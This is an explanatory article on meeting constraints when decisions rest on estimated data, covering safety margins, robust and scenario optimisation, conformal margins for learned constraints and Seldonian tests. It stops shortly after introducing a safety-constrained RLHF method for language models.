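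Turbulent days probably explain part of the difference. El Karoui studies returns in which a common random factor scales all assets' returns up or down in each period, and proves that, within this class, investors underestimate risk least when returns are normal. When this factor varies widely, a few turbulent periods dominate the estimates, so the sample contains less information than its length suggests. An investor who corrects the estimate with the formula for normal returns will then still underestimate the risk.

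A requirement on the average return can also fail. If the investor estimates the expected returns too, the portfolio meets its target according to those estimates, but El Karoui shows that for ambitious targets the true expected return is lower because of the same selection effect.

### What keeps the errors small

If every term in a constraint has the same sign, no terms cancel, so an error of at most 0.1% in each term changes the total by at most 0.1%, however many terms there are. The plant without a scrubber is an example, because emissions from different units only add up. When signs differ, an analyst can calculate the magnification before acting by adding the absolute values of the uncertain terms and dividing the sum by the right-hand side. This requires only the solution and the estimated coefficients.

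The magnification depends on the chosen action, so another action for the same problem may magnify errors much less. Ben-Tal and colleagues found another antenna design that violated no constraint in simulations with errors of 0.1%, and for the NETLIB problems, such robust solutions had objective values almost as good as the optimum computed without accounting for errors.

A portfolio's estimated risk is trustworthy if the investor chose the weights without looking at the returns used to estimate it. Bouchaud and Potters note that the estimated variance is then unbiased. If the investor puts equal amounts into 50 assets, an estimate from 100 normally distributed observations has a typical error of 14% in the variance, or about 7% in the volatility. The number of assets doesn't affect this error, because the investor estimates the risk of only one portfolio. Michaud (1989), as quoted in *MVP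 drawbacks*, warned that unconstrained mean-variance optimisation can perform worse than equal weighting because it tends to "maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions".

An investor who does optimise needs many more observations than assets. Under the formula, keeping realised volatility within 5% of the estimate takes about 21 observations per asset, or four years of daily returns for 50 assets. Collecting ten times as many observations doesn't help if the number of assets also grows tenfold, because p/n stays the same. Adding older returns can also be a problem, because companies and markets change, and those returns may no longer describe the distribution of future ones.

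Investors can also estimate fewer quantities by using a *factor model*, which assumes that a few common influences, such as the movement of the whole market, explain why assets move together. When Basak and colleagues used three factors, the estimate rose to 1.64% and the realised figure rose from 1.46% to 1.93%. The estimate was closer to the realised figure, but the portfolio followed the index less closely, apparently because the three factors left out some of the ways in which stocks move together. Shkolnik, Kercheval and colleagues (2024) write in *Portfolio selection revisited* that the few parameters of a factor model can themselves contain substantial, hidden estimation error.

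## How is a safety margin computed from data, and what does it cost?

The plant's operators can work out a margin from the same measurements that give them the estimate. The average of n measurements, m̂, has a standard error of 0.5/√n. If this average is roughly normally distributed, it falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true mean in only 5% of samples. The operators therefore add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate and plan for the higher figure:

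x = 100 / (m̂ + 1.645 × 0.5/√n)

With 25 measurements and an estimate of exactly 1 kilogram per unit, they plan for 1.16 and produce about 86 units. The margin cuts the chance of an infeasible plan from 50% to 5% and typically reduces output by 14 units a month. The remaining violations are also smaller, with a median of 3.3 kilograms instead of 7.2.

The table gives the typical output for other sample sizes and confidence levels. An operator who knew the true mean would produce 100.

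| Units measured | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 85.9 | 81.1 | 70.1 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 89.6 | 82.4 |
| 2,500 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |

The lost output shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Raising the confidence level sacrifices much more output with 25 measurements than with 2,500. If the operators also have to estimate the standard deviation from 25 units, the factor of 1.645 becomes 1.711, and they lose another half a unit of output.

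This formula fails when rare, large values dominate the mean. In the earlier example where one unit in a hundred causes all the emissions, most samples of 25 units contain only zeros. The estimated mean, the estimated standard deviation and the margin are then all zero.

### The robust counterpart

Most real problems have many uncertain numbers. In robust optimisation, the constraint must hold for every value in a chosen *uncertainty set* U, and Ben-Tal and colleagues call the resulting problem the *robust counterpart* of the original. For a linear constraint with uncertain coefficients a₁ to aₚ, it reads:

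a₁x₁ + … + aₚxₚ ≤ b for every a in U

This looks like infinitely many constraints, but only the worst a matters. Suppose each coefficient can differ from its estimate âⱼ by up to δⱼ, whatever the others do. The worst case then adds δⱼ|xⱼ| to each term, and the constraint becomes

Σ âⱼxⱼ + Σ δⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

The second sum is the safety margin. It grows with the size of the individual terms, even when they cancel in the first sum. A plan that relies on huge offsetting quantities, like the PILOT4 solution, therefore needs a huge margin, which can lead the optimiser to choose a different plan.

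This version, which goes back to A. L. Soyster in 1973, is very cautious. Suppose a company has 100 sources that each emit an estimated 1 kilogram a month, and it knows each figure to within 10%. Soyster's margin is 100 × 0.1 = 10 kilograms, which is enough even if all 100 estimates are too low by the full 10%. If the errors are independent and average zero, the estimates will practically never all be that low at once.

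An *ellipsoidal* uncertainty set leaves out such extreme combinations. It replaces the sum of the possible errors with the square root of the sum of their squares, times a safety factor Ω:

Σ âⱼxⱼ + Ω √(Σ δⱼ²xⱼ²) ≤ b

If the errors are independent, average zero and never exceed δⱼ, the true constraint fails with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. With Ω = 3.72, this bound is 0.1%, and the company's margin is 3.72 × √(100 × 0.1²), or 3.7 kilograms instead of 10.

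Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed another way to make Soyster's model less conservative. The decision-maker chooses a *budget of uncertainty* Γ and protects against any Γ coefficients taking their worst values while the others equal their estimates. A budget of zero gives the plug-in decision, and a budget of p gives Soyster's solution. In the example, a budget of 38 gives a margin of 3.8 kilograms. This margin is also enough when all 100 coefficients are wrong, as long as their errors total no more than 3.8 kilograms, so the risk is again below 0.1%. A linear program stays linear with a budget, which makes it easier to solve than with an ellipsoid.

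Both reductions depend on the errors being independent. If the company measured all 100 sources with the same faulty meter, the errors could add up to the full 10 kilograms. Ben-Tal and colleagues recommend the ellipsoid as a model of random errors only when there is strong reason to believe the errors are random and large ones are very rare.

Their antenna example shows how much the shape of the uncertainty set can matter. They built two designs to withstand errors of 0.1% in the amplifications. The one based on Soyster's model has an unwanted response of 0.110, and the one based on an ellipsoid has 0.065. In simulations with errors of 2%, twenty times what they had planned for, the ellipsoidal design fell outside its permitted range by at most 0.009, and the other design stayed within its range. The original design had a calculated response of 0.018, but tiny errors ruined it, so robustness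 sacrifices much less performance than the gap between 0.018 and 0.065 suggests.

### Sample averages with a tighter threshold

A simpler method keeps the plug-in calculation but applies a stricter limit than the real one, as the plant does when it tightens its limit on average emissions. For a chance constraint that allows a risk of ε, the decision-maker calculates the share of n recorded cases in which an action would have been unsafe, and accepts the action only if this share is at most some q below ε. *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007) gives conditions under which solving the sample problem at a stricter risk level yields a truly feasible action with high probability, and estimates the sample size needed.

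The necessary gap between q and ε follows from another standard inequality, the Chernoff bound. If an action's true risk is above ε, the probability that it passes the test is at most exp(−n × D(q, ε)), where

D(q, ε) = q ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε))

D is the *relative entropy*, which measures how hard it is to mistake a risk of ε for a risk of q. With 10,000 cases and a tolerated risk of 5%, setting q to about 4.5% keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a given action below 5%. The action can then fail in at most about 450 of the recorded cases, rather than 500, and still be accepted.

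This guarantee requires independent cases from the true distribution but no assumptions about its shape. However, it applies to one action chosen in advance, and an optimiser compares many. The share of unsafe cases also changes in jumps as the action varies, which makes the optimisation difficult.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach avoids counting. The decision-maker draws N *scenarios*, meaning possible values of the random quantities, and picks the best action that respects the limit in all of them:

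maximise v(x) subject to c(x, ξᵢ) ≤ b for i = 1, …, N

The scenarios can be past observations or draws from a model. The solution will be safe in most scenarios that the decision-maker has not seen, for a reason that is easy to follow. Imagine drawing one more scenario, which makes N + 1 in total. The action chosen from the first N can violate the new constraint only if adding that constraint would change the solution. In a convex problem with p decision variables, at most p of the N + 1 constraints can have this property. All the scenarios come from the same distribution, so the last one is no more likely than any other to be among these p. On average, the probability that the chosen action is unsafe in a new scenario is therefore at most

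p / (N + 1)

Calafiore and Campi proved that this bound holds for any distribution. *Convex* here means that if two actions are safe in a scenario, any mixture of them is safe too. The proof also assumes that the sampled problem has a single best solution, but if there are several, a tie-breaking rule can select one.

An average does not show how often a sample leads to a risky action. Campi and Garatti bound the probability that the chosen action's risk, V, exceeds a tolerated level ε:

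P(V > ε) ≤ Σ (N choose i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to p − 1

The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than p heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With one decision variable it is (1 − ε)^N, so 59 scenarios are enough for 95% confidence that the risk is at most 5%. The bound is exact when p constraints always determine the solution, but in other convex problems the true probability can be lower.

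Suppose there are ten decision variables, and the decision-maker will accept only a one-in-100,000 chance of ending up with an action that is too risky. Campi and Garatti calculate that 581 scenarios suffice for a risk of 5%, 2,942 for 1%, and 29,513 for 0.1%, so making the tolerated risk ten times smaller takes about ten times as many scenarios. Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional scenarios. For a risk of 5%, about 310 scenarios give 95% confidence, and fewer than twice as many give 99.999%. Calafiore and Campi's earlier rule, derived from the average risk alone, would have required 3,999 scenarios for 95% confidence at the same 5% risk.

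With 581 scenarios, the average risk is at most 10/582, or 1.7%. The decision-maker was willing to accept 5%, and the difference is the extra caution needed for high confidence. The method becomes more cautious as scenarios are added. Someone who tolerates 5% but uses all 29,513 recorded scenarios gets an average risk of at most 0.03% and may give up a lot of value. One solution is to drop some of the most restrictive scenarios. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2011) extends the guarantee to this case, so the decision-maker can see how much value is gained by dropping each scenario and how much doing so weakens the bound.

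### Distributionally robust optimisation

*Distributionally robust optimisation* applies the worst-case idea to whole distributions. The decision-maker forms a set U of distributions that could plausibly have produced the data and requires

E_Q[c(x, ξ)] ≤ b for every distribution Q in U

If U is a confidence set at level 1 − β, the chosen action is feasible with probability at least 1 − β, however the optimiser found it. U might contain all distributions whose means and variances lie within certain ranges, or all distributions within some distance of the observed frequencies.

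There are many ways to measure this distance. In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) ask which method predicts costs with the least unnecessary pessimism. They consider any rule that turns the observed frequencies into a predicted cost for each action, provided the prediction varies continuously with the frequencies. The decision-maker picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. A *disappointment* occurs if that action's true expected cost exceeds the prediction. The paper requires that, whatever the true distribution, the probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as exp(−rn) as the sample size n grows, for a rate r that the decision-maker chooses.

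For problems with finitely many possible outcomes, they prove that one rule is best. It predicts the highest expected cost over all distributions P that satisfy

Σ P̂(i) × ln(P̂(i)/P(i)) ≤ r

where P̂(i) is the observed frequency of outcome i. The left-hand side is the relative entropy again, now for any number of outcomes. A rule that predicts a lower cost for even one possible set of frequencies must break the required rate under some distribution. This is a strong result, because nothing in the question forced the answer to be a worst case over distributions. It carries over to constraints in one direction: if a decision-maker accepts only actions whose predicted cost is within the limit, the chosen action can be infeasible only when there is a disappointment.

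When P̂ comes first in the formula, the set includes distributions under which outcomes missing from the sample can still happen, provided the decision-maker knows they are possible. The more common version reverses the order and excludes those distributions. For the plant where one unit in a hundred emits 100 kilograms, suppose a sample of 25 contains only zeros. With r = 0.12, the set contains every probability of a 100-kilogram unit up to 11.3%, the highest at which such a sample would still occur 5% of the time. The worst-case mean is 11.3 kilograms, so the plant makes eight units. That is safe, but the true mean is 1 kilogram, so the plant could have made 100. The reversed version would set no limit on output.

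In a preprint of the same paper, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) show that for small r, the rule adds an amount to the average cost that is proportional to √r times the standard deviation of the observed costs. The factor is √(2r), so setting r = 1.353/n gives the plant's margin of 1.645 standard errors. The two methods are therefore closely related, but the theorem keeps r fixed as the data grow. If the plant chose r to match its 95% margin with 100 measurements and never changed it, then with 2,500 measurements it would still produce about 92 units, when a 95% margin would allow 98, and its chance of a violation would be practically zero. To hold that chance at 5%, the plant would have to shrink r as data accumulate, and the theorem doesn't show that the rule is best for that purpose.

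Van Parys and colleagues also bound the probability of disappointment for finite samples. With k possible outcomes, it is at most (n + 1)ᵏ × exp(−rn). If emissions per unit could take ten different values and the plant had 1,000 measurements, r would have to be 0.072 to bring this bound down to 5%. The margin would then be about seven times the usual one, and output would be about 84 units instead of 97.

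### Why it costs so much to cover every action

An easy way to guarantee that the optimiser picks a feasible action is to make sure that every action that looks feasible really is feasible. Lam and Qian observe that most methods rely on this reasoning and that the margin it requires grows with the size of the problem.

Consider again the test with 10,000 recorded cases and a tolerated risk of 5%. If there are K possible actions, the probability that at least one infeasible action passes is at most K times the probability for a single action. To keep this below β, the decision-maker needs

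K × exp(−n × D(q, ε)) ≤ β

If each decision variable has 100 settings, ten variables give 10²⁰ actions. The table shows how q must change to keep 95% confidence.

| Decision variables | Possible actions | Largest share of unsafe cases allowed in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single fixed action) | 1 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 3.0% |
| 50 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 1.1% |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.1% |

With 111 variables, the rule would reject even an action that was safe in all 10,000 cases. For continuous variables and smooth constraints, Lam and Qian report that the margin scales as √(p/n), where p is the number of decision variables and n is the number of data points, so a reasonably small margin requires n to be much larger than p.

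Confidence sets similarly have to be larger when there are more random quantities. Suppose a constraint depends on m unknown means, and the decision-maker estimates them with independent errors of equal size. For one action fixed in advance, a 95% margin is 1.645 standard errors of that action's estimated cost, whatever m is. A set that contains all m means at once with 95% confidence has to extend 4.3 standard errors in every direction for m = 10, and 11.2 for m = 100. Another popular set contains all distributions within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of the data. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. To guarantee that the set contains the true distribution, its radius has to be of order n^(−1/m) for n data points. With ten random quantities, halving that radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

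Margins this large can be necessary. An optimiser that can weight 100 estimates freely could choose weights that line up with the estimation errors, and the total error would then be about ten standard errors. The minimum-variance portfolio in the previous section shows that optimisers do exploit errors this way. But other goals and constraints usually keep the chosen action from lining up with the errors so closely, and then most of the margin is unnecessary. The calculation for K actions also gives a larger margin than needed, because it adds up the risks of neighbouring actions as if their errors were unrelated.

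A set can also provide a valid safety margin without containing the true distribution, as long as the worst case over the set is at least as high as the true cost of each action the optimiser might choose. According to Lam and Qian, such sets can be much smaller, and their size grows at most in proportion to the number of decision variables. The scenario approach covers only the chosen action, but it still needs a number of scenarios proportional to p. A decision-maker can avoid most of the dependence on dimension by computing a few candidate actions with different margins and testing them on fresh data.

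### Is the price worth paying?

The value lost to a safety margin is roughly the margin's size times the rate at which value rises as the limit is loosened. That rate varies greatly between problems, so a large margin can reduce value very little in one problem while a small margin causes a severe loss in another.

Ben-Tal and colleagues found that protecting solutions to the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called this surprising. It is probably because these problems have many solutions of almost equal value, and the solver happened to return one that relied on fragile cancellations. For errors of 1%, the loss rose to as much as 10% in some problems. They also found that Soyster's model and the ellipsoidal one gave similar results here, so Soyster's extra caution doesn't always make the objective much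 worse. In constraint 372 of PILOT4, for instance, one variable causes most of the uncertainty, so independent errors do little to cancel each other out.

The right confidence level depends on how much harm a violation does relative to what production earns, so it need not be 95%. Suppose the plant earns one dollar per unit and each kilogram above the limit does h dollars of harm. Making one more unit always earns a dollar, and it does about h dollars of harm if the plan is already over the limit. The best margin therefore makes the chance of a violation about 1/h. If h is 20, the right chance is 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. If h is 2, the right chance is one half, and the plug-in decision needs no margin. Choosing a confidence level implicitly puts a price on the harm, even though people often impose a constraint because they can't name one.

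Worst-case reasoning is easier to justify for constraints than for the value being maximised. Gotoh, Kim and Lim, in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out of Sample*, find that distributionally robust solutions sometimes earn more on new data than solutions based on the plain sample average, but are not guaranteed to. A decision-maker who also considers best-case distributions can always find a solution that beats the sample-average one. However, optimistic solutions are more sensitive to errors in the model, and with little data it may be hard to tell how much optimism to use.

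### Guarantees for a decision made once

All these methods except the purely worst-case ones state their guarantees as probabilities, and people disagree about what such a guarantee is worth for a single decision. Ben-Tal and colleagues, who raised the "pension fund lottery" objection, accept probabilistic guarantees for a call centre because it serves thousands of customers, so a 1% chance of a long wait means about 1% of them will be dissatisfied. They reject the same reasoning for a problem like PILOT4 because its true coefficients are fixed but not known exactly, so it probably makes no sense to ask for their distribution. At most, one could describe how the measured values would vary around the true ones.

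However, the confidence level 1 − β requires only this. The plant's 95% margin is based on how estimates vary around a fixed true mean. The objection therefore applies to probabilities assigned to the unknown coefficients themselves, not to the confidence in the method. A regulator who oversees 1,000 plants that use the method can expect about 50 infeasible plans. For a manager who uses it only once, the guarantee is more like a record of how reliable the method is over repeated use.

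Calafiore and Campi point out that the probabilities in the scenario approach sometimes describe how much importance the decision-maker attaches to different cases, so the tolerated risk ε doesn't have to be a frequency. An engineer designing one bridge could require it to withstand 99% of the loads on a weighted list, without claiming that anyone will ever draw a load at random.

Robust optimisation only partly avoids the problem. Its guarantee holds without any probabilities as long as the true values lie in the uncertainty set, but somebody has to decide how large to make the set. Ben-Tal and colleagues acknowledge that even a confidence interval around a measured value contains the true one only if nothing very unusual happened during the measurement. They argue that sets are nonetheless practical because an engineer who wants to be safer can enlarge the set. In a chance constraint, the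 probabilities must add up to one, so giving more weight to one danger means giving less to something else.

The disagreement matters less when the probabilities are tiny, because almost anyone would accept a one-in-a-million risk even for a single decision. With 2,500 measurements, the plant can raise its confidence from 95% to 99.999% by giving up two or three more units a month. With 25 measurements it would have to give up about 16, so its managers need to decide what a 5% chance of being wrong means to them. Such high confidence also depends on the measurements being a fair sample of what the plant will produce, and the chance that they aren't is probably much greater than one in 100,000.

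## Does a model that passes its tests make the chosen action safe?

The plant's operators know how emissions depend on output and lack only one number. In many other problems, nobody can write down the constraint. Analysts need a slow simulation, an experiment or past records to learn how a decision affects the lowest pressure in a water network, the yield of a reactor or the toxicity of a drug combination. They often fit a machine-learning model to these data and optimise with the model in place of the true constraint. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) mentions food aid, chemotherapy and concrete mixtures among the applications.

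A model can pass tests on held-out data and still be wrong about the chosen action, because those tests use typical actions and an optimiser rarely picks a typical one.

### A margin for random actions

*Split conformal prediction* turns such a test into a safety margin. Write the true constraint as h(x) ≤ 0 and the model's version as ĥ(x) ≤ 0. After fitting the model, the analysts draw m new actions at random, find the true value of h for each, and record the model's error, h(x) − ĥ(x). The margin q̂ is the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. For one more action X drawn in the same way,

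P( h(X) ≤ ĥ(X) + q̂ ) ≥ 1 − α

When the inequality inside the brackets holds for an action, the margin *covers* that action. With 99 test actions and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest error. The new action's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90%. This argument does not require normally distributed errors or a good model, but a bad model gets a large margin.

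The analysts then accept an action only if ĥ(x) + q̂ ≤ 0. A random action will be both accepted and infeasible at most 10% of the time, but this alone does not guarantee that the optimiser's action will be feasible at least 90% of the time. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee of this kind under an extra assumption. Among truly feasible actions, and likewise among truly infeasible ones, the probability that the margin covers an action must not depend on whether the optimisation accepts it.

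Ovalle and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail if the accepted actions lie mostly where coverage is poor, and they regard some such assumption as unavoidable. For infeasible actions, it is very strong. The optimisation accepts an infeasible action only when the margin fails to cover it, so the assumption can hold among infeasible actions only if the optimisation accepts practically none of them, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish.

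### Exact coverage and an infeasible choice

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* uses a small example to show how completely a coverage guarantee can fail for the chosen action. An action is a pair of numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the model ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error is u. If the test actions are spread evenly over the square, 90% coverage requires a margin of about 0.9, which tightens the model's constraint to v ≤ 0.1. This margin covers the error for every action with u below 0.9, which is 90% of the test actions.

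Suppose the objective rewards a large v and also depends on u. The optimiser always sets v to 0.1. If the objective favours a small u, it sets u to 0, and the sum is 0.1, which is within the limit. If the objective favours a large u, it sets u to 1, and the sum is 1.1, which breaks the constraint. The share of infeasible choices therefore equals the share of objectives that favour a large u, which can be anything from 0 to 100% at any coverage level.

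Raising the coverage to 99% tightens the constraint to v ≤ 0.01, so the bad choices have a sum of 1.01 instead of 1.1. The violations are smaller but just as frequent. The same thing happens if the model's constraint is v ≤ 0.5, which makes its errors average zero, so the violations don't depend on the model being optimistic on average.

The example differs from the optimizer's curse, in which an optimiser selects actions that look good because of random errors. Here the objective happens to favour a region where the model is wrong, and a larger test sample would not change that.

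Keeping the optimiser close to the training data would not help in this example, because the data cover the whole square, with as many points near the bad corner as near any other. Zhu and Burer study such restrictions, called *validity domains*, because models often go wrong when they extrapolate. Their version reduced infeasibility in two stylised problems.

### Can reweighting the data repair the margin?

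When test data differ from the cases of interest, statisticians commonly reweight the data. If 20% of the test days were hot but 40% of future days will be, they give each hot day twice its usual weight. In general, a case's weight is its probability in future use divided by its probability in the test data.

This works only if the test data can contain the kind of action the optimiser chooses. When the constraint is active, the optimiser returns an action at which ĥ(x) + q̂ is exactly zero. In the square, these actions form the line v = 0.1, and a random action has no chance of landing exactly on it. No set of weights can turn evenly spread points into points on that line. *Selected-Risk Calibration* proves that the required weights don't exist whenever the model's errors have a continuous distribution and the constraint is active for at least some objectives. In one of its experiments,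 the constraint was active at 64% of the chosen actions in one problem and 70% in another.

Reweighting the data can work if the decision-maker chooses actions at random with known probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and collects data under it. If a new policy takes no action more than three times as often as the safe policy does, its risk is at most three times as high, and reweighting the data gives a more precise estimate of that risk. The method uses such estimates to decide how far the new policy may depart from the safe one. Under certain stability conditions, this keeps the expected loss within a chosen limit. But the new policy can never settle on a single action from a continuous range, whereas an ordinary optimiser does.

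Prinster and colleagues also warn that analysts who use ordinary conformal margins to select a policy lose the coverage guarantee, because the policy then depends on the test data.

### A reactor, a chemical plant and a water network

*Selected-Risk Calibration* measures the problem on three engineering benchmarks, using a simulator to compute the true value of the constraint. Each benchmark has five fitted models and 200 objectives per model. The margins covered between 88.9% and 94.0% of random actions, close to the intended 90%.

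| Problem | Requirement | Infeasible choices without a margin | Infeasible choices with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | Minimum benzene output | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | Minimum product flow | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | Minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin made almost no difference, and in six of the 15 runs it led to slightly more violations. In two of those six, the margin was negative. The models had been fitted to be conservative and appeared too conservative on the test data, so the conformal method loosened the constraint.

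A separate experiment on the reactor and the chemical plant tested whether the optimiser's choice of actions caused the loss of coverage. It compared random actions, chosen actions, and random actions about as close to the model's boundary as the chosen ones. Over 30 runs, the margin covered 89.5% to 99% of the random actions, but its coverage of the chosen actions was below 90% in 26 runs and fell as low as 17%. In almost every run, its coverage of the random actions near the boundary was 12 to 70 percentage points higher than its coverage of the chosen ones, so being near the boundary doesn't explain the loss.

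When the experimenters added a penalty that pulled the solver towards a safe action, coverage rose as the penalty got stronger and eventually reached 100% in 28 of the 30 runs.

A stricter margin can help, but it worsens the objective. On the reactor, raising the intended coverage from 90% to 99% made one type of model cover all its chosen actions, but their objective values were 20 to 26% worse. With a neural network, coverage of the chosen actions was still only 76 to 96%.

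These results are hard to reconcile with those of Ovalle and colleagues, who used the same reactor and reported that at least 90% of the chosen actions were feasible with every type of model they tried. *Selected-Risk Calibration* reports that their method leads to infeasible choices in 33% of cases on the reactor. Part of the gap probably comes from the objectives, because two of the five kinds used in *Selected-Risk Calibration* deliberately steer the solver towards actions where the model's predictions about meeting the requirement are more optimistic than usual.

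However, the coverage experiment drew its objectives the same way Ovalle and colleagues did. With a neural network and their type of margin, coverage of the chosen actions was still below 90% in all five runs. An action without coverage can still be feasible if it has slack, so coverage and feasibility rates can differ. Ovalle and colleagues also used the same calibration data for all 100 of their problems, so their success rate may be partly due to a favourable sample.

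### Testing the chosen actions

One response is to account for the decision when training the model. In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) penalise both predictions that lead to infeasible decisions and predictions that rule out the truly best decision. The user sets the balance between the two penalties. This gives some control over how often decisions violate constraints, but it doesn't guarantee a rate on new problems, so the result still needs testing.

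A guarantee requires testing the actions that the solver chooses. A company often trains a model once and then solves many problems with it as prices and demands change. Each new objective and the action the solver returns for it form one trial, which either ends in a violation or does not. *Selected-Risk Calibration* calls the probability of a violation the *selected risk*. Analysts can estimate it from the fraction of trials that end in a violation, without knowing anything about the model or the solver.

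The method it proposes works as follows:

1. The analysts use one set of objectives to choose a margin and then fix it.
2. They solve 300 new problems with this margin and check every returned action in the simulator.
3. They certify that the selected risk is at most 12% if there are no more than 19 violations.

If the risk were 12%, a test would produce 36 violations on average, and fewer than one test in a thousand would produce 19 or fewer. The test is so strict because the analysts certified 40 margins and wanted 95% confidence in all of them together, which leaves an error probability of 0.05/40 for each. They could have accepted 26 violations with a single margin, but only 15 with 1,000 margins.

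Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. The study then tested 30 of the 40 on 200 more objectives each. Of these, the 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. Repeating the full certification changed the verdict for only one margin, which had 18 violations the first time and 28 the second. Its violation rate over all trials was 7%, so the second test rejected a margin that was probably good enough. The threshold is so strict that a margin with a true risk of 7% fails more often than not.

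The method needs many simulator runs. For one level of cost, it took 1,500 runs to choose among five shapes of margin and 300 more to certify the chosen one, whereas Ovalle and colleagues had trained and calibrated their reactor models on 1,000 data points in total. As in the scenario approach, a lower risk target requires more trials. To show with 95% confidence that a single margin has a risk of at most 1%, analysts need 299 trials without a violation.

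Checked actions can help design a margin as well as certify one. *Selected-Risk Calibration* also fits a correction to the model's errors at 100 chosen actions and 2,000 actions near the boundary. When this correction sacrificed as much of the objective as Ovalle and colleagues' method, it reduced infeasible choices to 7% on the reactor, 8% on the chemical plant and 10% on the water network, compared with 33%, 34% and 44% for their method. On the water network, where the model was much more accurate, some simpler margins did as well as the correction or slightly better.

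The certificate applies to the average violation rate over objectives. If a company uses the same margin for five kinds of problem, four might have almost no violations while the fifth has them half the time, and the overall rate could still be below 12%. A different solver, or the same solver with different starting points, could return different actions and would need a new certificate.

### Testing a few candidates on recorded cases

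Analysts don't need a simulator if they know how cost depends on the action and the random quantities, and lack only the distribution of those quantities. They can then calculate whether any proposed action would have been safe in each recorded case. Lam and Qian use this in a two-phase method. Analysts first compute candidate actions from one part of the data, using margins ranging from very small to very large. They then use the rest to pick the best candidate that passes a safety test.

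The test only has to allow for errors in the candidates, whereas margins that cover every action grow with the number of decision variables. If the errors of 50 candidates were independent, each candidate would need a margin of about 3.1 standard errors for 95% confidence in all of them, compared with 1.645 for a single candidate. In practice, neighbouring candidates are similar, so their errors are strongly correlated and a smaller margin is enough.

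Lam and Qian also prove that, under some conditions, the single-candidate margin is enough when data is plentiful and the candidates are closely spaced. The test then selects candidates close to the best one, and these have almost the same error.

The test problem had ten decision variables and a constraint that had to hold with 90% probability. With 200 data points, half for each phase, the chosen action was feasible in 97.5% of 1,000 repetitions, above the intended 95%. Its objective value was 24% better than that of a standard conservative method, even though that method was given the true mean and covariance. The standard method stays 2.15 standard deviations from the limit because its formula has to work for many distributions. The data here were normally distributed, so 1.28 would have been enough.

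Splitting the data leaves fewer measurements for testing, and for simple problems it isn't worthwhile. If the plant's operators tested their plan on only 12 of their 25 measurements, the margin would typically limit them to 81 units instead of 86. Splitting would gain them nothing, because they have only one quantity to choose.

### Tests that may return no solution

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make such a test part of the learning algorithm itself. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

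P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is what the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour, where values above zero are unacceptable. The algorithms use one part of the data to find a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass, then test it on the other part. If the test can't establish with enough confidence that the candidate is acceptable, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

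One experiment used entrance exam scores to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, and the average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 grade points. The Seldonian versions kept that difference within 0.05, the limit the user had set.

In another experiment, a simulated patient with diabetes needed a rule for how much insulin to inject before meals. An algorithm without the safety test often proposed rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the initial rule until it had one to five months of data, then improved on it.

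UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language guide to the approach, explains that the algorithm needs the option of returning nothing because a user may ask for something impossible, or demand high confidence while supplying little data. The guide adds that users don't have to know what causes the undesirable behaviour. In the insulin example, they only have to recognise low blood sugar in past records.

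The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution, and "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable. Suppose a hundred hospitals use such an algorithm at 95% confidence on a problem for which every candidate is slightly unsafe. About five of them could receive a solution, and all five solutions would be unsafe. A user who receives a solution therefore can't conclude that it is safe with 95% probability, because that also depends on how often the candidates are safe. The same caution applies to a certified margin.

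Many of these tests are also only approximately valid. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms *quasi-Seldonian* when they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that the average of finitely many observations is exactly normally distributed.

### Language models with a learned measure of harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies a Seldonian test to language models. Developers often fine-tune such models on human judgements. Here, one learned model scores how helpful a response is, and another, the *cost model*, scores how harmful it is. The algorithm maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit, with an added margin. It then tests the resulting model on prompts it set aside.

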